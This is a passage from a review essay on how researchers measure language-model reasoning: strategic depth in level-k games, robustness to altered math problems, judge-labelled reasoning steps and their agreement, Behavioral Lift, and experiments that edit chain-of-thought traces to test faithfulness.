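| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 89.5% (99.5%) | 91.0% (100%) | 86.5% (89.0%) | 86.7% (89.4%) |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 91.0% (95.5%) | 92.5% (100%) | 83.5% (94.0%) | 86.0% (98.3%) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.5% (96.5%) | 87.5% (95.5%) | 88.0% (89.5%) | 71.1% (80.6%) |

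DeepSeek and Qwen did about as well in the ring game as in the Nash demand game, so they can't have relied on subtracting a constant. Gemma scored lower in the ring game, and its performance across the games fell at depths 9 and 10.

Sonnet was exactly right about half the time and nearly always within one level. A model that was right up to depth 4 and one level short at greater depths would be exactly right in 40% of trials, or 44% in the ring game, so this pattern accounts for most of Sonnet's results. The researchers checked every step in the numbers each trace worked through, such as 70, 68, 66. Sonnet's errors came from working through the wrong number of best responses, not from miscalculating them. A test that only marked answers right or wrong would have missed this difference, since both kinds of mistake would have lowered the score.

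Sonnet's shortfall may not reflect a limit on its depth, though. It began at depth 5, where the prompt's wording changed. For the first four depths, the prompt described the opponent in words, for instance as someone who assumes that the other player is "a basic strategist". From depth 5 onwards, it gave the opponent's level as a number and explained what the levels meant. Sonnet may have counted the numbered levels from a different starting point. Using the same kind of description at every depth would settle this.

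### Inferring the opponent's depth from its play

In the second condition, the prompt did not describe how the opponent reasoned. The model could instead look up 30 of the opponent's earlier choices, which the researchers had simulated with some randomness. The results below are for the least random histories, and the range covers the four models.

| Game | Exactly right, opponent described | Exactly right, history only | Within one level, history only |
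|---|---|---|---|
| Modified money-request | 49–91% | 81–91% | 81–91% |
| Ring 11–20 | 41–87% | 55–66% | 56–71% |
| All-pay auction | 54–93% | 10–18% | 78–90% |
| Nash demand | 49–88% | 1–3% | 1–6% |

A player with a history of the opponent's moves doesn't need to infer the opponent's depth, though Zhang and Sarkar conclude that inferring depth from play is much harder for the models than following a description. If the opponent nearly always asks for 60 in the money-request game, the best response is 58, which takes one step to find however the opponent arrived at 60. Sonnet improved from 49% to 81% in this game when it had a history instead of a description. This fits with Sonnet having trouble with the number of steps rather than with each step.

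The randomness in the histories may explain much of the fall in the other games. The researchers counted only the best response to the opponent's intended choice as correct, but the opponent didn't always make that choice. Under their formula, a level-4 opponent in the all-pay auction bids 4 about 63% of the time, 5 about 23% and 6 about 9%. Against this opponent, the bid they counted as correct, 5, earns 4.0 points on average, while a bid of 6 earns 4.9. In the Nash demand game, the demand they counted as correct against a level-4 opponent, 15, earns about 5.6 points on average, while a demand of 12 earns about 8.9.

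A model that responded sensibly to the history would therefore seem to be one level off in the auction and about three levels off in the Nash demand game. This matches the table, where the auction scores are good if an error of one level is allowed, but the Nash demand scores are still poor. A result at depth 10 of the money-request game has a similar explanation. The models asked for 70 in 64 of 80 trials, although they had identified the opponent's usual choice of 52. The study treats this as a return to the level-0 choice. However, the opponent chooses 52 only about 76% of the time, so the answer scored as correct, 50, earns about 68 points on average, while asking for 70 guarantees 70. We can't determine from the scores alone whether the models reasoned in this way, but the scores are only weak evidence of a failure.

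The study also found that models did better with histories when their traces described the opponent as thinking about the model's own choice. Sonnet was right in 40.3% of these trials and 19.3% of the others. But these trials were only 6% of its total, and they may have been concentrated in the games or depths where the scoring was most favourable.

### Agreement between the trace and the action

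Zhang and Sarkar measured depth in the trace as well as in the action. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, read each trace and copied out the number that the tested model predicted its opponent would choose. Claude Opus 4.8 did not see the opponent's description or the tested model's action. If the tested model predicted the level-5 choice, for example, the researchers gave the trace a depth of 6.

When the prompt described the opponent, the average depth of the traces and the average depth of the actions were almost identical throughout. This is useful evidence that the prompt changed more than the wording of the traces, because a model that wrote about many levels of strategy but chose as it would have without them would have deep traces and shallow actions. The true agreement is probably somewhat lower than reported, because the researchers had to leave out trials in which either number matched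 no depth or more than one, and those trials are more likely to have confused traces.

Agreement between the written steps and the action does not prove that the steps caused the action. The model might have chosen 58 before writing anything and then produced a chain of numbers leading to it, or the same internal process might have produced both. Testing this requires changing a written step and checking whether the action changes too.

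### Two other measures of strategic depth

*K-Level Reasoning* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) presents a method meant to increase strategic depth. It resembles a self-prompted ladder, but a program outside the model controls the number of rounds. The program first prompts the model to predict what each opponent would do if that opponent anticipated no one else's moves. It then prompts the model to decide based on these predictions. For greater depth, the program runs this procedure for each opponent before prompting the model to decide for the player. With five players, one decision takes 5 requests to the model at the method's second level and 21 at its third.

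They tested GPT-4 on the game of guessing 80% of the average. The method won 65% of rounds on average against opponents using seven different prompting methods. A prompt that asked the model to predict the opponents' choices and then decide, all in one response, won 40%. On a scale based on human players, the method raised GPT-4's depth from 0.25 to 1.89, close to the 1.91 scored by financial newspaper readers who had played the game. The method was at its third level, but its first level involves no anticipation, so we would expect a depth of about 2.

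The program changed the overall procedure by making GPT-4 produce a series of predictions it would not usually have made. But the model only had to take one step at a time, so the results don't show that it could keep track of the levels itself. The method also used several times as many requests as the alternatives. The guessing game assigns a different number to each depth, at least for the first few levels. However, the players in this study saw the results of earlier rounds, so a player could also do well by noticing that the winning number kept falling. Zhang, Mao and colleagues also report a win rate of 59% in a negotiation over fruit and vegetables, compared with 54% for ordinary step-by-step prompting. Zhang and Sarkar show that a simplified version of that game has the same flaw as dividing the coins. The method may still be better at negotiating, but a successful offer is poor evidence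 of how many levels the model reasoned through.

Liu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *CHBench*, estimated depth statistically instead. Six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, played each other in 15 two-player games for 30 rounds per game. The researchers then used two statistical models to find the mixture of levels that best explained the choices. In the first, each player responds only to the level just below, and in the second, each player responds to a mixture of all lower levels. The average levels ranged from 0.66 to 1.13 under the first and from 0.44 to 1.25 under the second. Llama had the highest level under the first but only the third highest under the second.

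Liu and colleagues stopped at level 3 because adding more levels hardly improved the fit. This could be because of the games rather than the models. Some of the games have only two actions, so players at levels 1, 2 and 3 can't all choose different ones. In the prisoner's dilemma, one of the 15 games, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Players at every level above 0 therefore defect, and no number of rounds would show whether a player who defects has thought one step ahead or three.

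The same problem affects the study's comparison of conditions. The estimated level rose for all six models when they saw earlier rounds, and fell for five when they could discuss the game with an adviser, which was another instance of the same model. A player who has seen earlier rounds can respond to the opponent's usual choices, without reasoning more deeply. Discussion may have made some of the language models more cooperative, and the statistical models can represent cooperation only as a low level or an error.

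### Problems with the same structure

A test of abstraction can use similar logic, changing a problem's names and numbers but keeping its structure. A solver that has worked out the structure should still be able to solve every version, while one that has memorised the original or relies on a superficial feature should do worse.

GSM-Symbolic (2024) made this approach popular. It turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a widely used set of primary-school word problems, into templates with interchangeable names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. Many models did worse on the new versions. People had to write each template by hand, but later studies automated this step.

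Xu, Lawrence and colleagues (2025), in *RE-IMAGINE*, had a language model translate each problem into a short Python program. They altered the program, translated the change back into words and ran the new program to get the right answer. Suppose some ducks lay 20 eggs a day, and their owner eats 3, uses 5 for muffins and sells the rest for $2 each, earning $24. The study tests three levels:

- The first level is the original problem.
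- The second level keeps the required calculation but changes the details. The ducks might lay 26 eggs, which gives $36, or the problem might mention how long the muffins take to bake.
- The third level leaves the original text in place and adds a sentence that revises it, such as "Assume the muffins now need 7 eggs", which gives $20.

Most of the models, which dated from 2023 and 2024, scored around 95% on the original problems. Nearly all of them lost about 10 percentage points when the numbers changed. Irrelevant information lowered scores less, especially for the larger models, and the third level lowered them most. The researchers checked 50 altered problems of each type by hand and found that at most 7% were invalid, too few to explain these drops.

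Extra length does not explain the difficulty of the third level either, because models did worse on revised problems that took three calculations than on original problems that took seven. Lawrence's *A Ladder of Reasoning* describes the altered problems as no harder than the originals for someone who uses the correct strategy. That is reasonable for a change of numbers but doubtful for the third level, where the solver has to work out which earlier statement the new sentence replaces. A solver that fails there may have extracted the problem's structure correctly but failed to revise it.

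The study's tests with computer code show more directly that superficial features matter. In one test, the model has to find a condition that stays true throughout a program's loop. Xu and colleagues added variables that didn't affect the solution. Models did worse when the added variables had names similar to the original ones than when they had names like "junk_0", so the models were using the names to decide what to ignore.

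Most models did much better on altered problems when the prompt included solved pairs of original and altered problems. This looks like a selection change, but the prompt also gave the models the answer to the original version of the problem they had to solve, which may have helped in a different way.

### Whether the errors are just bad arithmetic

A model may understand a problem and still get a variant wrong because the new numbers are harder to multiply. *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) raised this objection and tested understanding and arithmetic separately. It used four versions of the same problems to test Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The last column shows how much four of the models gained on average from reasoning step by step instead of answering at once.

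| Task | Example | Right answer | Gain from written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full problem | Weng earns $12 an hour and works 50 minutes. How much does she earn? | 10 | 62.8 points |
| Arithmetic only | What is 12 × (50/60)? | 10 | 58.7 points |
| Formulation with numbers | The full problem, but give the expression | 12 × (50/60) | 17.6 points |
| Formulation with letters | Weng earns $x an hour and works y minutes. | x × (y/60) | 6.7 points |

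Without written reasoning, the models were much better at setting up the calculation than at carrying it out. Llama 3 8B found the right expression with letters for 45.7% of the problems and Qwen 2.5 32B for 76.8%. Written reasoning mostly helped with the arithmetic. Cheng and colleagues argue that researchers have often mistaken arithmetic errors for failures of reasoning, including when models score lower on variants of problems. Their measurements inside the models also suggest that they represent the operation similarly whether a problem uses letters or numbers.

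Whether the models do better at arithmetic or formulation depends on the problems. On SVAMP, an easier set in which each problem needs just one calculation, they often did better at arithmetic. Replacing the letters with others, which leaves the structure unchanged, also lowered Llama's score by up to five points. Arithmetic can't explain this drop, so some of Llama's formulations depended on which letters were used.

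The objection is strongest for models that answer at once, but in most studies of variants the models write out their calculations. Researchers can remove arithmetic from the model's task altogether by asking it for a program and having a computer run it. Zhou, Bardoliya and colleagues (2026) did this in *Program-of-Thought Reveals LLM Abstraction Ceilings*, using 1,121 GSM8K problems and 6,701 variants that differed from them only in their numbers. One program should solve a problem and all its variants, so a model that has extracted the structure should write essentially the same program each time.

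| Model | Written reasoning: originals / variants | Programs: originals / variants |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.9% / 72.5% | 88.9% / 75.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.0% / 81.1% | 97.0% / 83.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 97.3% / 72.6% | 94.6% / 80.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 97.0% / 73.8% | 96.8% / 77.0% |

Using programs raised these four models' scores on variants by 2 to 8 points, so arithmetic slips were part of the problem, but gaps of 13 to 20 points remained. On harder problems from the MATH dataset, the gaps with programs were usually above 20 points.

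Much of the remaining gap probably has causes other than a failure of abstraction, which is how Zhou and colleagues explain it. They estimate that the recorded answer is wrong for about 8% of the GSM8K variants and 17% of the MATH variants, so a perfect solver would appear to lose about 8 and 17 points. They report that removing these variants changed the gaps only modestly, which is hard to reconcile with those percentages.

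Rounding accounts for another part. If 24 children travel in vans that hold 8, dividing gives 3 vans. With 26 children, dividing gives 3.25, but the right answer is 4. The original numbers often divide evenly, so a program that only divides solves the original and fails on the variant. Automatically rounding Llama 3.1 8B's answers raised its accuracy on variants by about 7 points. Forgetting to round up is a real mistake that the original problem would never have revealed, but it is a much narrower failure than not understanding the problem's structure.

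### Consistent answers and correct answers

Zhou and colleagues also tried to train models to treat variants alike. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on programs that solve GSM8K problems, with one version using the original names and numbers and another using variables instead. Llama became more consistent. The number of problems it solved in the original form but got wrong in at least one variant fell from 431 to about 212, but the number it got wrong in every form rose from 20 to 48.

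The researchers call this "consistency without correctness" because the gap between originals and variants hardly changed. But with automatic rounding, Llama's accuracy on variants rose from 76% to 83%, so it also became more correct. The gains didn't carry over to the MATH problems, and they largely disappeared when the model reasoned in words instead of writing programs. This suggests that it had learned a format more than a general skill.

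Still, a solver can be consistent without being correct. One that divides and never rounds up uses the same operation on every van problem but gets many of them wrong. Its errors reveal the operation, just as the answer 5,151 revealed the formula for the sum. An abstraction prompt could likewise make a model apply the same wrong principle to every variant. Researchers should therefore compare the wrong answers within a family as well as count them.

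A prompt or training method that helps a model extract structure should also reduce the gap between originals and variants. If it raises both scores equally, better arithmetic or a clearer format could explain the gain. *AbstRaL* reports a training method that reduces the gap. The method replaces the numbers in a problem with symbols and trains the model to write a solution using those symbols. A separate equation solver then inserts the numbers. Training rewards the model for correct final answers and for symbolic solutions that resemble a reference solution.

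The project tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 100 original GSM-Symbolic problems and on variants with new names and numbers. With ordinary step-by-step examples in the prompt, the model scored 95.0% on the originals and 87.7% on the variants. After the training, it scored 91.0% and 90.2%. One would expect this change if the model had partly relied on familiarity with the originals before, though the drop on the originals is only four problems. The gap also closed for a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which went from 38.0% on the originals and 34.0% on the variants to 44.0% and 44.6%.

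Some of this stability comes from the design, since changing a number can't affect a solution that contains only symbols. When the 7-billion-parameter model did every step without outside tools, including replacing the numbers and calculating the answer, it still scored 90.0% on the variants. Without the trial-and-error part of the training, it scored 78.5%, worse than with ordinary examples in the prompt. So besides writing in symbols, the model had to learn to write symbolic solutions that fitted the problem.

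The training also helped the model ignore irrelevant information. On another set of GSM8K variants, which added a related but useless detail to each problem, its score rose from 76.3% to 82.3%. This improvement depended on the format of the solutions, in which the model listed the sub-questions and then quoted the relevant facts for each. When the researchers trained the model on symbolic solutions without these parts, it scored 66.8% on the problems with useless details but still 88.1% on those with new names and numbers. Ignoring particular numbers and ignoring irrelevant facts are evidently different skills, so a test of abstraction needs both kinds of variant.

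## Studies that label the steps in written reasoning

On most problems, different operations lead to the same answer, so researchers have to look in the trace for the one the model used. They usually label the trace's steps, for instance as planning, calculating or checking. Labelling works on any problem, and a language model can label hundreds of thousands of traces. But labellers see only the words, so they can easily mistake a change in wording alone for a change of operation.

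### Dividing and labelling a trace

Researchers first choose what to label, which may be a whole trace, each sentence, or spans of any length, which can overlap. They then define the labels and have people or a language model (often called a judge) apply them. Suppose someone adding the numbers from 1 to 100 writes: "I need the total. Only the last number matters. 100 × 101/2 = 5,050. The outer pairs each add up to 101, so that looks right." A labeller might mark the four sentences as setting a goal, selecting information, deriving a result and checking it.

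Researchers can compare the sequence of labels across traces. A graph can also show where labeled spans overlap. Li and colleagues use one kind of link when one span follows another, a second when one lies mostly inside the other, and a third when the two cover nearly the same text.

The solver who described term-by-term addition in lofty language would probably get a label for abstraction, even though the procedure was ordinary addition.

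### How well labellers agree

Two labellers can often agree by chance. If each of them marks a random 10% of steps as checking, they will agree on 82% of the steps, mostly because neither marked them. Researchers therefore tend to report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Labellers who agreed on 91% of the steps in this example would have a kappa of 0.09/0.18, or 0.5.

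Agreement is very high when the label is simple. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), labellers only had to decide whether a model had mostly tried to solve a problem or mostly concluded that it was unsolvable. On 100 traces, the judge's kappa with each of two people was 0.94, almost as high as the 0.96 between the two people. In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026), three small models assigned a category to every sentence, with a kappa of 0.72. They disagreed most about whether admitting an error counted as correcting it or as changing strategy. *BiasTrace* (2026) labels reasoning behaviours linked to biased answers. The judge's kappa with people ranged from 0.30 to 0.84 depending on the label, after the researchers dropped two labels with lower agreement.

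Agreement can be much lower for agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), a person and a model labelled the same 56 steps. The person found reasoning in 8 and the model in 18, and their kappa was 0.14. The sample is small, but stronger judges also disagree. In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026), Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro all gave the same detailed label to 330 of 523 spans, or 63%. The 523 include only spans that all three models had picked out, so the figure leaves out disagreements about where a step begins and ends.

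Labellers may also differ in how abstractly they describe the same text. For *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), a person and a language model separately named 15 groups of similar reasoning steps. Eight names matched exactly and six matched partly. The person sometimes chose concrete names such as "Calculate physical properties", while the model preferred general ones such as "Applying Known Formulas". A judge that prefers general names might find more abstraction in a trace than a person would.

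### Twenty-eight elements in people and models

Li and colleagues' taxonomy has 28 elements in four groups.

| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Invariants (properties of valid reasoning) | 4 | logical coherence, building complex ideas from simpler ones |
| Meta-cognitive controls (managing one's own reasoning) | 5 | self-awareness, goal management, evaluating progress |
| Representations (ways of organising information) | 7 | sequential, hierarchical, causal |
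| Operations (procedures applied to that information) | 12 | abstraction, checking a step, backtracking |

Not all of these are steps. Logical coherence, for example, is a quality of the reasoning as a whole.

The researchers used GPT-4.1 to label 192,212 traces from 18 models. Most came from 16 text models working on 10,597 problems. Another 18,000 came from a collection of image problems. People and models had prepared those traces in advance, so they are weaker evidence of how a model reasons unaided. GPT-4.1 marked the relevant spans and scored each element as absent (0), partly present (1) or present (2). The researchers refined its instructions using two people's labels on a pilot set, but they do not report how well its final labels agreed with people's.

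For the human comparison, 236 people thought aloud while solving some of 30 problems, producing 1,346 transcripts. Ten of the problems were story problems that required finding a calculation. Ten asked for a diagnosis and a remedy, such as why a friend is slow to answer texts and what to do about it. The other ten were case analyses involving several parties and no single goal. Fifteen text models each solved every problem once. Longer traces contain more elements, so the researchers adjusted the scores for length.

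Every element in the human traces also appeared in the models' traces, where 25 of the 28 were more common. Some of this difference may come from comparing speech with writing, since people thinking aloud often skip well-practised steps. Two controls, awareness of the circumstances (0.62 versus 0.51) and self-awareness (0.86 versus 0.80), were more common in people.

The human traces have a higher average score for self-awareness because of the incorrect ones, in which some people remarked that they were bad at this kind of problem. Only 38% of the human traces were correct, while most of the models' were. Among correct traces, the models scored slightly higher for self-awareness, at 0.87 versus 0.82.

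A clearer difference appears between types of problem. The table shows how scores changed from story problems to case analyses.

| Element | Change in people | Change in models |
|---|---|---|
| Checking individual steps | −0.16 | −0.76 |
| Evaluating overall progress | −0.08 | −0.72 |
| Goal management | +0.08 | −0.38 |
| Self-awareness | +0.12 | −0.16 |

Li and colleagues conclude that models monitor their reasoning when they can recompute the answer, while people monitor theirs more when they are uncertain. Developers train reasoning models largely on problems with checkable answers, which fits this conclusion. However, people's checking had less room to fall, since their average score for checking steps across all 30 problems was 0.41, compared with 0.67 for the models.

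### Elements and correct answers

Logical coherence averaged 1.81 in people's correct traces and 1.02 in their incorrect ones, but the models' correct and incorrect traces differed by less than 0.2. A model's failed reasoning therefore tends to read as smoothly as its successful reasoning. Li and colleagues conclude that failure is easier to see in human traces, but scores for checking steps differed more in the models (0.79 in correct traces and 0.21 in incorrect ones) than in people (0.55 and 0.32).

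These comparisons don't show that coherence or checking produced the right answers. GPT-4.1 also decided which answers were correct by comparing them with a reference answer. For open-ended problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference, and an answer counted as correct if GPT-4.1 rated it at least as good. A spoken answer might be rated worse than the reference because it rambles. Problem type could also explain the results, since models check more on story problems and, in the larger collection, also did better on them, averaging 72% compared with 56% on case analyses.

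The abstraction label was slightly more common in the models' incorrect traces (0.83) than in their correct ones (0.77), though this may again reflect the type of problem, since both people and models used more abstraction on case analyses. Backtracking was more common in the models' correct traces on the 30 shared problems, but it was associated with failure on algorithmic problems in the larger collection. Going back to an earlier step may mean that a model has made a mistake or that it has noticed one.

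Elements were more closely associated with correct answers on ill-structured problems, which have unclear goals and several acceptable solutions, than on well-structured ones. Li and colleagues measured how much more often an element and a correct answer occurred together than chance would predict. The average was 0.217 for ill-structured problems and 0.091 for well-structured ones. The researchers suggest that success on a well-structured problem depends more on carrying out a known procedure accurately. A label for calculating doesn't show whether the calculation was right.

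### The order of steps

Li and colleagues compared the order of steps by summarising many traces as a single path of up to seven elements. The typical path starts with the element that most often comes first and then follows the most common links. The successful path uses the elements and links most strongly associated with correct answers.

Models most often began by deriving consequences from the given facts, doing so in 36% of traces on algorithmic problems and 45% on diagnosis problems. The successful path for both types began with picking out the relevant information. Many abstraction prompts contain similar advice.

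However, the links in a path can come from different traces, so there may be no trace that follows the whole path. The contrast between people and models also varies. On case analyses, picking out relevant information came second in the typical human path and third in the models'.

### Turning successful traces into prompts

Li and colleagues then tested whether models would do better if told to follow the successful path. For each problem type, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 turn the path into written guidance, which they put before the problem. Under the guidance for dilemmas, the model should first isolate the competing values and constraints, then generate and organise possible responses, and finally examine the decisive details while checking for consistency.

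The researchers tested 15 open-weight models on 11 types of problem, giving each model 50 problems of each type. The table shows changes in percentage points for three groups of five models.

| Models | All problems | Well-structured | Ill-structured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest five | +5.3 | +5.9 | +9.7 |
| Middle five | +1.0 | +4.7 | +2.7 |
| Weakest five | −3.6 | −2.7 | +0.8 |

The strongest models gained the most on dilemmas (18.8 points) and only 2.0 points on design problems. The weakest models lost accuracy overall, but on average they did not lose any on ill-structured problems. Individual models varied widely. One of the weakest models, based on Llama 3 8B, gained 21.3 points on ill-structured problems and lost 22.7 on well-structured ones. Li and colleagues suggest that following a plan while solving a problem is demanding in itself, so weaker models lose more from the distraction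 than they gain from the plan.

The researchers conclude that strong models have the necessary elements but do not use them unprompted, which would make the effect of the guidance a selection change. This has some support, since the elements were already common in the models' ordinary traces and the guidance contained no facts about individual problems. But they don't report labelling the guided traces, so we can't tell whether the models followed the new order or whether those that did gained more.

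Besides setting an order, the guidance listed five concrete actions for each element, such as separating real conflicts from those that disappear once the assumptions are clear. It was 1,215 words long for dilemmas and 344 for story problems. A model might benefit from this advice in any order, or from any long prompt that encouraged a thorough answer. A simple control would be to test the same advice with its phases shuffled.

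The grading is another problem, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote both the guidance and the reference answers for open-ended problems. The guidance may have led models to cover the points that Claude would cover, which would raise their scores even if their reasoning was no better. This matters most for the ill-structured problems, which showed the largest gain.

The choice of problems could also have produced part of the pattern. Each model was tested on 50 problems, half of which it had originally solved and half of which it had failed. If a model usually solves 90% of problems, some of those failures will have been bad luck, so it would score higher just by trying again, while a model that usually solves 15% would score lower. Comparing the guided answers with new unguided ones would remove this effect, but Li and colleagues do not say whether they did so. They must at least have graded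 the answers again, because the strongest models' unguided score was 59.0% rather than 50%.

The gains could plausibly come from a change in selection, but the experiment does not rule out that they came from useful advice, answers closer to the reference, or chance.

### Behavioral Lift

Training can also change how often models use certain steps. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, compared reasoning models with ordinary ones to see whether the behaviours that training makes more common are the ones that accompany correct answers. They collected 15,282 traces from 15 models on six sets of problems. The models had 3 to 9 billion parameters, and seven could also read images. GPT-4o judged which of nine behaviours appeared in each trace.

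The researchers defined a behaviour's Behavioral Lift as the share of correct answers among traces with the behaviour, minus the share among traces without it. For example, if 70% of traces with self-correction reach a correct answer and 60% of those without it do, the Lift is 10 percentage points. The Lift doesn't show that the behaviour caused the difference.

Harder questions can distort Lift, because they may produce both more hesitation and more wrong answers. The researchers therefore had two versions of a small model, Qwen3-4B, answer each of 250 mathematics problems eight times, and compared traces with and without a behaviour on the same question. The table gives results for six behaviours. The first column covers a set of mathematics problems called MATH-500, and the second covers all eight text-only models.

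| Behaviour | How common: reasoning / ordinary models | Lift | Same question, reasoning model | Same question, ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-correction | 54.6% / 12.5% | +12.4 | +26.7 | +7.8 |
| Testing hypotheses | 42.8% / 12.8% | +1.0 | +4.8 | +2.8 |
| Acknowledging uncertainty | 43.5% / 8.1% | −13.9 | +0.6 | −9.4 |
| Confidence calibration | 66.1% / 67.9% | +79.6 | +30.5 | +51.8 |
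| Knowledge alignment | 78.9% / 74.4% | +80.3 | +59.6 | +72.8 |
| Self-awareness | 52.6% / 36.8% | +52.7 | +18.7 | +15.8 |

The label "confidence calibration" means that the certainty a model expresses fits the strength of its written reasoning, not that its stated probabilities match its success rates. "Knowledge alignment" means using appropriate facts and methods, and "self-awareness" means noticing what can't be determined from the given information.

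The first three behaviours were three to five times as common in reasoning models on these problems, but had a low or negative Lift. The other three had a high Lift and, apart from self-awareness, were about equally common in both kinds of model. Nyandwi and colleagues call this the Amplification-Lift Gap. Longer traces have more room for every behaviour, but length doesn't fully explain the difference in frequency. Among text traces of similar length, the first three behaviours were still more common in reasoning models, except in the shortest fifth of traces.

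Only part of this pattern held when answers to the same question were compared. Acknowledging uncertainty still had little or no association with success. But self-correction, which training makes much more common, did accompany success in the reasoning model. It was nearly as good a sign of a correct answer as confidence calibration, and a better one than self-awareness.

Self-correction may have a low overall Lift because it happens when something has gone wrong. Among traces in which GPT-4o found a failure, those with self-correction were correct 39 percentage points more often than those without it.

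The gap in frequency does not seem to be due to the models' small size. At 32 billion parameters, a reasoning model that reads images corrected itself in 61.3% of its traces, compared with 11.3% for the ordinary version. The Lift rankings were also similar for seven leading commercial and open models on difficult science questions, although the researchers could label only the models' visible responses.

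### A judge that knows the answer

The result for confidence calibration is less convincing than it looks, because GPT-4o was given the correct answer while labelling. A judge with that information can easily label the same confidence as excessive when the model's answer is wrong and justified when it is right.

Something like this seems to have happened. GPT-4o found well-calibrated confidence in 84.7% of the correct text traces but only 0.6% of the incorrect ones, even though 30.8% of the incorrect traces acknowledged uncertainty. If the label depended only on whether confidence matched the reasoning, we would expect a fair number of incorrect traces to receive it for expressing suitable doubt about weak reasoning.

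Nyandwi and colleagues argue that the label measures more than correctness, because it was present in only 3.4% of "lucky guesses" (correct answers with faulty reasoning) but in 95.9% of traces with sound reasoning. However, GPT-4o also decided which traces were lucky guesses and which were sound. If it based every label on an overall impression of the trace, the labels would show the same pattern. Knowledge alignment has a similar problem, since a judge who knows the answer can more easily tell which method was appropriate.

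The study's other checks don't address this possible bias. GPT-4o also labelled the traces in the same-question comparison. The rankings held when the researchers randomly changed up to 20% of the labels, but knowing the answer would cause systematic errors, not random ones. Agreement with other judges on confidence calibration was moderate to high (kappa of 0.56 to 0.81), but this is reassuring only if those judges did not share the bias.

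A better test would hide from the judges whether the answer is correct. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* did this and also hid which model wrote the trace. A capable judge might still solve the problem itself, so researchers could also show it only the part of the trace before the final answer.

In a small prompting experiment, Nyandwi and colleagues told a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model to match its confidence to its reasoning, identify the relevant knowledge and notice missing information. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 84.8% to 90.6%, but fell to 80.2% when they instead told it to express doubt at every step. The effects were in the same direction on two other sets of questions, though neither was statistically significant on the harder set.

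The intended behaviours may not have caused the gain. On MATH-500, the label for confidence calibration rose only from 58.6% to 62.0%. If that label partly tracks correctness, the extra correct answers alone could explain the rise. Self-awareness fell slightly, even though the prompt had asked for it. The largest change was a fall in acknowledging uncertainty, from 55.0% to 33.8%.

### Whether a labelled step did any work

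Even perfect labels would show only what a model wrote and when. The timing matters because a correction written after the final answer can't have influenced it. Nyandwi and colleagues measured when four behaviours first appeared, which was about a third of the way through the trace on average, and before the answer in 91% to 99% of traces. These steps could therefore have affected the answer, but the model might have reached the same one without them.

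Training can also make the wording of a step common before the stage in which the model is rewarded for correct answers. Nyandwi and colleagues tested a version of the open model OLMo 3 that had been trained on example reasoning traces but had not yet reached that stage. It corrected itself in 34.5% of its traces, compared with 1.0% for a version trained on ordinary responses. Typical signs of self-correction were "wait" and "actually", and a typical sign of hypothesis testing was "alternatively". As with the strategy labels on TruthQuest, a model could learn these phrases without learning the procedure that usually goes with them.

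Judges can agree on a description of a trace that doesn't match other evidence about how the model produced it. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), three judges read traces along with some summary measurements and assigned each to a category. Any two of them agreed 77% to 82% of the time, but their majority verdict matched labels based on the model's internal activity in only 24% of cases. The judges put 82% of cases in one category, so two judges choosing at random in these proportions would agree at least 67% of the time. The internal labels could be wrong too, and many steps fitted more than one category.

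Li and colleagues suggest testing this more directly by changing the outcome of a checking step and seeing whether the answer changes accordingly. If a model writes that its result has failed a check but gives the same result anyway, the check may be decorative, even if it was labelled accurately.

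## Experiments that alter the written steps

If a written step is part of a model's reasoning, changing the step should change the answer. Suppose a model in the Ring 11–20 game writes that its neighbours will choose 14 and then chooses 11, the best response. A researcher can change the 14 to 17 and have the model choose again. If the model uses its written prediction, it should now choose 14. If it still chooses 11, it probably arrived at that number another way, even though its trace and its action originally agreed.

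Such edits are easy to make, but it is harder to know what to conclude when the answer stays the same.

### Shortened traces and inserted errors

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, set the pattern for these experiments. They gave a chat model with 175 billion parameters eight sets of multiple-choice questions and changed its traces in four ways:

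- They cut the trace off after each sentence and asked for the answer.
- They had another model put a mistake into one sentence, and let the tested model continue from there.
- They replaced the whole trace with dots.
- They had a model reword the beginning of the trace without seeing the question.

In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those people own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. The inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%. The tested model then calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%. Its original answer of 7.2% was still available and slightly closer to 6%, so the mistake clearly had an effect.

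The table shows four of the eight sets. The middle columns give the approximate share of edits that changed the answer, averaged across all positions in the trace.

| Questions | Trace cut short | Mistake inserted | Accuracy without / with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% / 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% / 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% / 71% |
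| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% / 96% |

The model relied on its trace for algebra and hardly at all for easy science questions. On the logic questions, the trace influenced answers without improving them. Adding mistakes to the trace changed more answers than cutting it did on all eight sets, but some of the difference may be chance, because the model rewrote the rest of the trace after each mistake, with some randomness. A fairer comparison would have the model rewrite from the same point without a mistake.

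Replacing the trace with dots eliminated its benefit, and rewording it barely changed accuracy, so the benefit came from the trace's content and not its exact phrasing. On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing a trace more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did, probably because the larger model could more often answer correctly without one.

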